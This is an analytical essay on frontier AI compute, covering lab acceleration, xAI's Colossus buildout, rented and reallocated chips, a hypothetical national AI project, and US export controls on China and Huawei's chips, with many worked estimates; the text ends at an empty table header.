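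METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which now does part of the research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that this leaves out an important response. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Including that compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The calculation uses a model in which

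speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute would by itself make progress 1.37 times as fast, which is 45% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Quadrupling it would account for 90% of a doubling (calculation). Anthropic's total compute spending grew about fourfold a year, but part of that money went to serving users and part to higher prices. Its research compute probably grew less, which would make the 90% figure too high.

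The exponents are also assumptions. If research depended more on labor and less on compute, METR's original division would be closer to the truth. A better answer requires data on how much compute Anthropic's researchers used each year. The company has begun reporting its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

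### Causes that rose together

Between 2022 and 2026, labs got faster chips, bought more of them, hired more researchers and adopted new training methods. All of these grew quickly, so almost any of them will correlate with capability. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and time horizon both follow roughly straight lines on a logarithmic chart. This pattern would appear whether compute caused the progress, progress attracted the money for compute, or both.

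More models will help solve this problem only if they break the pattern, as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking do by combining recent methods with relatively little training compute. Their scores show that a developer doesn't need the largest run to get within a year of the frontier. But their developers could learn from research that others had paid for, including published methods that came out of much larger compute budgets. The low compute of their own runs is therefore weak evidence of how fast the frontier would have moved if every lab had been short of chips.

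## How fast a lab or a state could jump

A lab in a hurry can build faster than usual, rent a cluster that a rival has already built, or take chips away from its own users and experiments. A state could also combine the chips of several labs.

### 100,000 chips in 122 days

In 2024, xAI received quotes of 18 to 24 months for building a data center, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. Instead, it took over a Memphis factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020, and it says it built the first Colossus system there in about 122 days. Installing the 100,000 H100s took 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, so most of the time went to the building, cooling and power.

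Power was the hardest part to speed up. The factory had 15 megawatts, but 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts per chip (calculation). The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the regional grid, approved more than 100 megawatts. gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that a 150-megawatt substation was built in 97 days and that xAI ran 420 megawatts of gas turbines, at first without permits.

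The chips also had a lead time, which the 122 days probably don't include. xAI's 100,000 H100s equaled about 15% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2024 (calculation). A company without a large allocation from Nvidia could have converted the same factory just as quickly, but it would not have had the chips to fill it.

xAI's exact costs are not public. Kennedy, in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, called it a "multi-billion-dollar" cluster. Scaling down the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues estimated for the hardware of the later 200,000-chip system gives $3.5 billion. Epoch's 2025 figure for computing speed per dollar implies $45,000 per H100, or $4.5 billion (calculations). The building and power would have cost extra.

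Colossus was built quickly, but it was only 25% larger than the previous record holder, Google's site in Papillion. It let a newcomer, xAI, catch up with the leaders but not pull away from them. xAI took the lead in training compute later, with Grok-3 in February 2025, eight to ten months after work on the site began.

xAI then doubled the system in roughly 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 mark to five months after the 100,000 mark, so the 92 days probably don't cover the whole interval.

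Colossus 2 used the same methods but reached a gigawatt two to four months later than xAI had projected. xAI added power faster than it had for the first Colossus, at about 60 megawatts a month compared with 36. But Colossus 2 had to be more than six times as large to set a record, so it took about four times as long (calculations). *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes three converted industrial sites and a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant. Other labs can copy this only while they can find large empty buildings, turbines and a local government willing to accept them.

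### Renting a rival's cluster

Anthropic gained access to Colossus 1 much faster than xAI had built it. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole site, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of power, and would have the capacity within the month. SpaceX owned the site, having acquired xAI in February, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

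Anthropic needed the chips because it had underestimated demand, and customers were running into usage limits. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but first-quarter revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). ServeTheHome reported that Anthropic approached SpaceX and updated its limits for developers as a result of the agreement. The extra capacity therefore helped users first, although it could also free other chips for training.

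Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Because xAI gave up the chips that Anthropic gained, the gap between the two labs changed by more than that. Anthropic had about 1.8 times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025. Moving Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic would raise the ratio to about 4 if nothing else changed (calculation), but xAI was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time.

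Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the rate would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, well above the usual $2 to $4. At the usual prices, $15 billion would rent 430,000 to 860,000 H100-equivalents for a year (calculations). Outsiders can't tell how much of the payment was a premium without knowing how much of Colossus 2 the deal covered.

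The chips also varied in quality. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs* lists H100s, H200s and GB200s. If the total is 300,000 H100-equivalents, only about 50,000 of the chips were GB200s (calculation). The rest came in eight-chip servers, which are adequate for smaller models and experiments but bad at serving very large models quickly.

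Leasing also depends on the owner's consent. Musk said nobody at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector," and xAI could spare Colossus 1 because it had a larger site for its own work. Willison noted in June that Google had bought capacity from xAI too. A lab that expects to need its chips in a close race has less reason to rent them to a competitor, so leasing may become unavailable when it would be most valuable.

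### How labs divide their compute

Without anyone's consent, a lab could redirect only the compute it already has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much that is for the leading labs. The xAI figure comes from an earlier, rougher estimate.

| Lab | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
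| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | | 0.6–0.7 million | |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Most of the rest belonged to companies that might rent it out at the right price.

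Unlike the independent labs, Google and Meta could move chips to AI development from their other businesses. DeepMind used an estimated 46% of Google's running AI chips, so Google could roughly double DeepMind's compute by giving it the rest. Meta could do nearly the same for its lab (calculations). But Google would have to cut off cloud customers, including Anthropic, and Meta would have to take chips from the recommendation systems behind an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year.

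In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), half of its total compute spending. Anthropic's share was more than half. Final training runs are probably a small part of this R&D spending.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20. Reports disagree about what another figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-led work, while 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) describes it as safety's share of that AI-led work.

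Neither figure shows how compute is split between final runs, experiments and users, which a rival would need to know to estimate how far Anthropic could jump. One week is also a short sample, because a large run can start or finish between measurements. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of a fuller disclosure, in which 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to customers and 7% sits idle.

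### From a tenth of the chips to half

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a lab with that many used a tenth of them for its largest run, the run would reach 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision. With half of the chips, it would reach 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The lab could make this fivefold jump in a single three-month run. At the long-run rate of 4.5 times a year, training compute would take about 13 months to grow that much. Algorithmic progress would take about 11 months to give an equivalent gain if methods improve sixfold a year, or 18 months if they improve threefold (calculations).

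The lab's losses depend on which work it interrupts. Suppose half of its chips serve users, 40% run experiments and 10% do the final training run. Assume also that its revenue is running at $47 billion a year, as Anthropic's was in May 2026, and falls in proportion to the serving capacity it gives up. The table shows the resulting losses over the three months (calculation).

| Where the extra chips come from | Left for users | Left for experiments | Revenue lost |
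|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 50% of all chips | None | None |
| Users and experiments, in proportion | 28% | 22% | $5.2 billion |
| Users only | 10% | 40% | $9.4 billion |

The real loss could be smaller, because a lab would cut off free users before paying ones. It could also be much larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. Taking the chips only from experiments avoids this loss, but it stops the work that produces better methods. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lab that made no progress for three months would fall behind by a factor of about 1.6 (calculation). It would therefore lose roughly a quarter of the jump on a logarithmic scale.

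Renting the extra 700,000 H100-equivalents for three months would cost $3–6 billion at ordinary prices (calculation), about as much as the proportional cut. Reallocation is therefore not much cheaper than renting, but the lab needs no seller and its rivals may not notice. Customers would see tighter usage limits, but a surge in demand also led to tighter limits at Anthropic in early 2026, so the limits alone would not reveal a reallocation.

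A lab can make this jump only once. After going from a tenth of its chips to half, it could at most double the run again, and only by shutting down everything else. It could repeat a run of the same size, but further growth would have to come from new chips or longer runs. It would also need the serving chips back to earn anything from the new model, especially if a larger model costs more to run. If a rival did the same, the ratio between the sizes of their runs would return to what it was before.

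Some labs may have more room than the example suggests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is at most 2.7% of what the chips it had at the end of 2025 could do in three months at the same utilization. Using half of that capacity for one run would multiply the compute of a typical run by at least 18 (calculation). Anthropic could have made part of that jump at any time in 2026. It mostly didn't, which suggests it expected more benefit from using its chips for experiments and customers than from larger training runs. A lab close to losing a race might judge this differently.

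### Training across several sites

A single site seldom holds half of a lab's chips. In the example, half is 870,000 H100-equivalents, and no site was that large before mid-2026. Colossus 2 and Abilene are now that large, but the lab's fleet has grown too, so a lab that wants half of its current chips at one site faces the same problem.

The usual solution is to give each site a complete copy of the model and different training data. After each batch, the sites exchange the corrections they calculated, average them and update their copies. The amount of data they exchange is harder to handle than the delay from distance, since light takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber.

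A model with 1 trillion active and 8 trillion total parameters could be trained at two sites with 100,000 H100s each. If each site processes 100 million tokens per batch, the computing takes about 15 seconds. The sites must then exchange corrections to the parameters, which total 16 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A link carrying 10 terabits a second would move them in 13 seconds, mostly while the chips were busy with other work. A link a tenth as fast would need over two minutes, and the chips would be idle most of the time (calculations).

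Labs can exchange corrections less often or compress them, but the copies of the model drift apart and learn less from the same data. Adding sites also increases the amount of data in each batch, and beyond some size a larger batch barely improves each update. Every site has to wait for the slowest one. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because a distant site can generate text with a slightly old copy of the model and send back only the results.

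Different chips make the problem worse because they need different software and round numbers differently. About half of Anthropic's power capacity in late 2025 was in Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the rest was in Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Its easiest large run would have used only the New Carlisle site, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2, or 39% of Anthropic's total (calculation). A lab with chips scattered across many sites would find it harder to use the same share in one run.

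### A national project

A government could go further by merging several labs' chips and adding public money. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a program could achieve if it had political support and took over private companies' compute, but they did not recommend or predict one.

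Their budget came from history. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion today, and the Apollo program cost 0.8%, or $244 billion. They assumed the Apollo share for three years, with 80% going to hardware that improves 1.3 times a year per dollar. All the chips would then train one model for 100 days at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

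They checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales to US companies, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the formula above gives only 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP for that many chips (calculation). Their headline estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

By late 2026, private companies had already matched much of this without a national project, except for the run itself.

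| | Berg and Ho's project | Private industry in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion, 0.8% of US GDP | AI capital spending near $1 trillion worldwide, equal to 3% of US GDP |
| Chips | 27 million H100-equivalents in the US by the end of 2027 | About 50 million sold worldwide (calculation) |
| Power | 7.4 gigawatts at one site | 15.7 gigawatts of IT power across the 99 sites Epoch tracks; 1.2 at the largest |
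| Largest run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest with a public estimate |

If more than 54% of the chips sold so far are in the United States, the country already has the 27 million chips, a year early. Yet the largest training run with a public estimate is 400 times smaller than the one Berg and Ho described. A shortage of chips evidently did not limit that run. The chips are spread over many owners, and no owner wants to use all of its chips for one model.

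Berg and Ho's power estimate looks much too low. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 23 gigawatts of IT power, and they would still need about 11 gigawatts with the Rubin chips planned for Cedar Rapids (calculations). Berg and Ho appear to have assumed that a chip at 40% utilization draws 40% of its power, but a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. Without that assumption, their figure would be about 18 gigawatts. They hoped to power the project with 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027, or by expanding a site such as Abilene, which has since reached only about 0.8 gigawatts. The project would therefore have to train across many sites and accept the resulting losses.

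### Pooling chips or buying more

Berg and Ho expected a national project to bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years. About one of those years would come from pooling compute, which would give the project four to five times as much as the largest lab. Epoch's later estimates support a slightly smaller gain from pooling. The five labs in the table above had about 6.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. At the long-run growth rate, training compute takes 10 months to grow by that factor (calculation).

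New money would add less now than it seemed to in 2025. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $244 billion would pay for 6.4 gigawatts and about 7.7 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would be around a tenth of what the industry is on course to sell in 2027 (calculation). The state would also have to wait for data centers to be built and join the queue for chips, unless it used legal powers to move ahead.

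Pooling the labs' chips would provide more compute, and sooner. If the five labs still have about 40% of the chips in operation, they hold roughly 16 million H100-equivalents. Half of these could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 16-bit precision, 50 times the estimate for Grok 4 (calculation). This is an upper limit, because it leaves out losses between sites and the difficulty of training one model across Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Researchers from competing companies would also have to agree on one design.

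Pooling compute doesn't increase the country's total, and a rival state could merge its own labs in response. The ratio of compute between the two countries would then be the same as before, with fewer developers on each side.

Berg and Ho also warned that the emergency most likely to start such a project, for example a war over Taiwan, could cut off the supply of chips. The project could then still pool existing chips but not buy new ones. Even with enough chips, a jump of several hundredfold needs smaller trial runs to find which methods and systems fail at scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more people than expected, and Berg and Ho suspect this kind of work was part of the reason. Going from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in roughly tenfold steps would require two intermediate runs. At three months each, they would delay the final run by half a year (calculation).

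## Export controls as a test of denying a generation

A state can also try to hold a rival back by refusing to sell it new chips. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, so China is the closest thing to an experiment in competing with older hardware. The experiment is messy because the US government changed the rules almost every year, Chinese buyers found ways around them, and in 2026 the Chinese government rejected chips that the US was willing to sell.

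### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule barred chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips, including the A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 was as fast as the H100 in the number formats used for training, so for about a year Chinese labs could buy almost the same generation of chips as everyone else.

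In October 2023 the US removed link speed from its test for which chips could be exported to China, and the new rule barred Nvidia's A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory bandwidth. This mix made it weak for training but good for serving models.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 |
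| October 2023 | Bars the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM | Chinese firms have already stockpiled over 10 million stacks |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | A new administration announces in May that it won't enforce it |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | Official Nvidia exports pause |
| August 2025 | Starts to license the H20 | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
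| January 2026 | Considers H200 licenses case by case | Beijing holds back most imports |
| November 2026 | Requires licenses for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Data centers already doing so have 90 days to get one |

The H200 sales were the largest relaxation of the controls, but they supplied China with few chips. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the US. In July 2026, a US official told Congress that very few had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August. Each company's US license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import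 licenses*).

By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending in October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said the company had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

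The stored chips can't all have been sold that quarter, because they would have cost only $4,000 each (calculation). Either most of them still belonged to Nvidia or a middleman, or the count of stored chips is too high.

The newest rule concerns rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on November 19 and applies to data centers worldwide that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s (calculation). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for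 US-owned companies there. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it wanted to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits.

### One large Chinese site

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with the same cooling method that Epoch AI uses for American sites. They left out one of its three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The remaining four buildings had room for 286 megawatts of IT power.

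They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, spinning fans left colored "ghosts" because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Three of the four buildings were operating.

The images can't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each one with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000).

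This was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 when the study appeared in November 2026. Colossus 2 has since grown, which lowers the share to 5.5% (calculation). After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

In August 2026, Horinger reached the size that the world's largest site had reached two years earlier. This lag may grow to three years or more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in February 2028, a level that the world's largest site passed between September 2024 and February 2025.

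### National shares

Epoch AI estimates each country's AI compute from customs records of AI chip imports and estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Pilz and colleagues, who counted large supercomputers instead of imports, put the shares at 75% and 15% in 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese systems as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

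Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide, which fits the import data. But the 90% interval for the smuggling estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of China's total is right, China's share of the worldwide total could be anywhere from 8% to 15% (calculations).

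The evidence for smuggling is indirect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often differ, but seldom by a factor of six. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that smuggling significantly undermined the controls.

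**Overseas leasing** gives Chinese companies more compute without raising China's share of the world total, because a chip in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia's share even when a Chinese company rents it. Epoch AI also leaves these rentals out of its smuggling estimate, and notes that US rules generally allowed them at the time. About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the US and China. If Chinese companies rented a quarter of that, their share would rise from 10% to between 14% and 15% (calculation).

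The two routes can overlap in one company. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

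Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centers abroad. The article doesn't describe the signs, so this is weak evidence. If the claim is true, the controls kept Chinese labs from owning the newest generation at home but not from using it.

### Huawei's chips

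Huawei has replaced Nvidia as the largest source of new computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's, and its latest chip is worse than its predecessor in some respects.

| Ascend chip | Date | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s |
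| 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |
| 960 | Planned for 2027 | About 1 | |
| 970 | Planned for late 2028 | About 2 | 14.4 TB/s |

These figures come from Epoch AI. The speeds of the last two are calculated from Huawei's plan to double performance each generation. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so its figure uses 16-bit arithmetic, and the drop from 0.76 to 0.5 is not a perfect comparison. But the silicon did shrink, from two pieces of about 665 square millimeters to two of about 400.

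The likely reason is that Huawei lost access to TSMC. It had obtained enough TSMC wafers through another company for over a million 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. For the 950, it depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's, and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect.

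Nvidia's B200 shipped in late 2024, and Huawei's 970 should come close to matching it in late 2028. Epoch therefore expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind in chip performance until at least 2030.

Memory limits the number of chips more than silicon does. By SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Huawei has nowhere near enough HBM for that. Epoch traced where the memory for its 2026 chips would come from:

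| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM | 750,000 (950PR) |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 (910C) |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 (950DT) |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 (950DT) |

The total of 1.5 million chips is about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it would reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia made in 2026.

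The smuggling figures are the least certain part of this estimate, since Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. Errors in them hardly matter, though, because the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is so wide. Even smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei would raise Huawei's 2028 output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Serving and training on Ascend

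On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, and said the chips already handle large-scale user traffic. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports the company's measurements of 138 tokens a second for each user and a typical wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens. The wait is short largely because the system had already processed and cached 97.2% of the average input, leaving only about 2,800 new tokens to process (calculation). TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also describes the release as production code.

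This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can serve a current model at a useful speed, but no evidence that they can train one. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable, poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training as long as they can get them.

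That may be changing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The cluster would use half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 and supply about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Horinger (calculations).

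### Can power replace better chips?

China has plenty of electricity, and Huawei uses it to make up for slower chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and outperforms a GB200 rack of 72 packages, but draws four times the power. It uses about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same amount of computation. Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 gives the same ratio (calculations).

A country with spare power stations could accept inefficient chips. To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 3.1 gigawatts, which China could probably supply. But Huawei would also need 1.9 million chips, more than twice all the 910Cs it had sold by the end of March 2026 (calculations), and extra electricity doesn't increase the supply of chips.

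Construction at Horinger also suggests that power was not the main obstacle. Work began in October 2023, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of total power in less than half that time. One Horinger building was nearly complete in February 2025 but not fully running in March 2026. It still needed cooling towers, and Huawei may have had little reason to hurry without chips to put inside.

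Power could matter more later. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argued that China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it learns to make EUV machines while American labs run short of electricity. Epoch also doesn't expect China to make EUV machines until after 2030.

Serving very large models is an exception, because memory matters more there than arithmetic. The 950DT offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, if it costs the $20,000 that Epoch assumes. Huawei also plans systems that link 8,192 chips. One of these would hold about 1,180 TB of memory and could read all of it in 36 milliseconds. By Nesov's formula, it could serve a model of over 1,000 trillion parameters, several times larger than he expects any lab to train in 2028 (calculations). In practice, distant chips would share congested links, and Huawei hasn't published the figures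 needed to estimate the loss in performance.

### A large compute gap and a small capability gap

| Measure | China's position |
|---|---|
| Speed of the best domestic chip | 3–4 years behind Nvidia |
| Size of one of the largest sites | 2 years behind the world record |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | About a seventh of the US total |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's |
| Best models in late 2025 | Roughly 4–9 months behind |

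The last row is calculated from Epoch's capability index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in November 2025, scored between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and Grok 4, released that July. American labs therefore passed its level between February and July. Errors in the scores could move the result by three or four months.

If compute were the only difference, the gap should be wider. A sevenfold compute shortage equals about 13 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 22 months if it improves threefold (calculation). Chinese labs can narrow the gap by learning from published research and by using Nvidia chips bought earlier, smuggled or rented.

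Final training runs also need fewer chips than you might expect from the national totals. DeepSeek used 2.7 million chip-hours for the model behind R1, equivalent to about 1,900 chips running for two months. At 40% utilization, Horinger could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most Claude models of 2026 took, in about five weeks (calculations). That assumes the software works, which R2 gives some reason to doubt. The shortage probably limits serving users and running the experiments that produce new methods more than it limits final training runs.

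### Did the controls widen the lag or shorten it?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls work and that the US should keep them. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's production estimates support this, since three million H200s equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. The article also says that Huawei would produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Nvidia leads by a factor of about 25.

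Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* emphasizes that scarcity also gave Chinese developers a reason to build efficient models and adapt them to domestic chips, which now serve popular models and have begun to train some. Huawei learns where its software fails from each model that runs on its Ascend chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits this account. If 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, China turned away computing power equal to two thirds of Huawei's yearly output, apparently to protect demand for domestic chips.

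Both effects can be real, and they apply to different periods. The controls have clearly reduced the number of advanced chips China can make or buy in the 2020s. It is still unknown whether they will leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, so Huawei's progress isn't due entirely to the controls.

No one can observe how much compute Chinese labs would have had without export controls. Part of the sevenfold compute gap would probably exist anyway, because Chinese labs have less money to spend on chips than American ones. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2026, part of the gap has also been the result of Beijing's own choices.

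Comparing steps within China's supply chain gives a little evidence about how well export controls work. China lags most in lithography and HBM, which the US restricts, and least in electricity, networking and chip packaging, where restrictions are few or absent. Effective controls would produce this pattern. But the US chose to restrict steps where China was already weak, so the pattern would look similar even if the controls had done less.

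Export controls have been slow to take effect. The US barred exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, yet Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, trained on H800s, 25 months later. If labs use the H800 for frontier training for 3.9 years, as is typical of recent chips, they will stop around early 2027. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have been just as slow. Huawei was still building chips with stockpiled HBM in 2026, and those chips will be in use for years, so a memory shortage is unlikely to affect Chinese models much before 2027.

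## Where a government could intervene, and how soon it would matter

Export controls took years to limit Chinese labs, which kept using the chips they already had. A government that wanted to slow training worldwide, or in its own country, would face the same problem on a larger scale.

The table compares the main control points. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long an intervention would take to make the largest possible training run smaller than it would otherwise have been. Each estimate adds up the lead times from that step to a running data center. The estimates assume the intervention applies to every lab, since a lab restricted on its own could rent chips from others.

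| Control point | Main actors | Jurisdiction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
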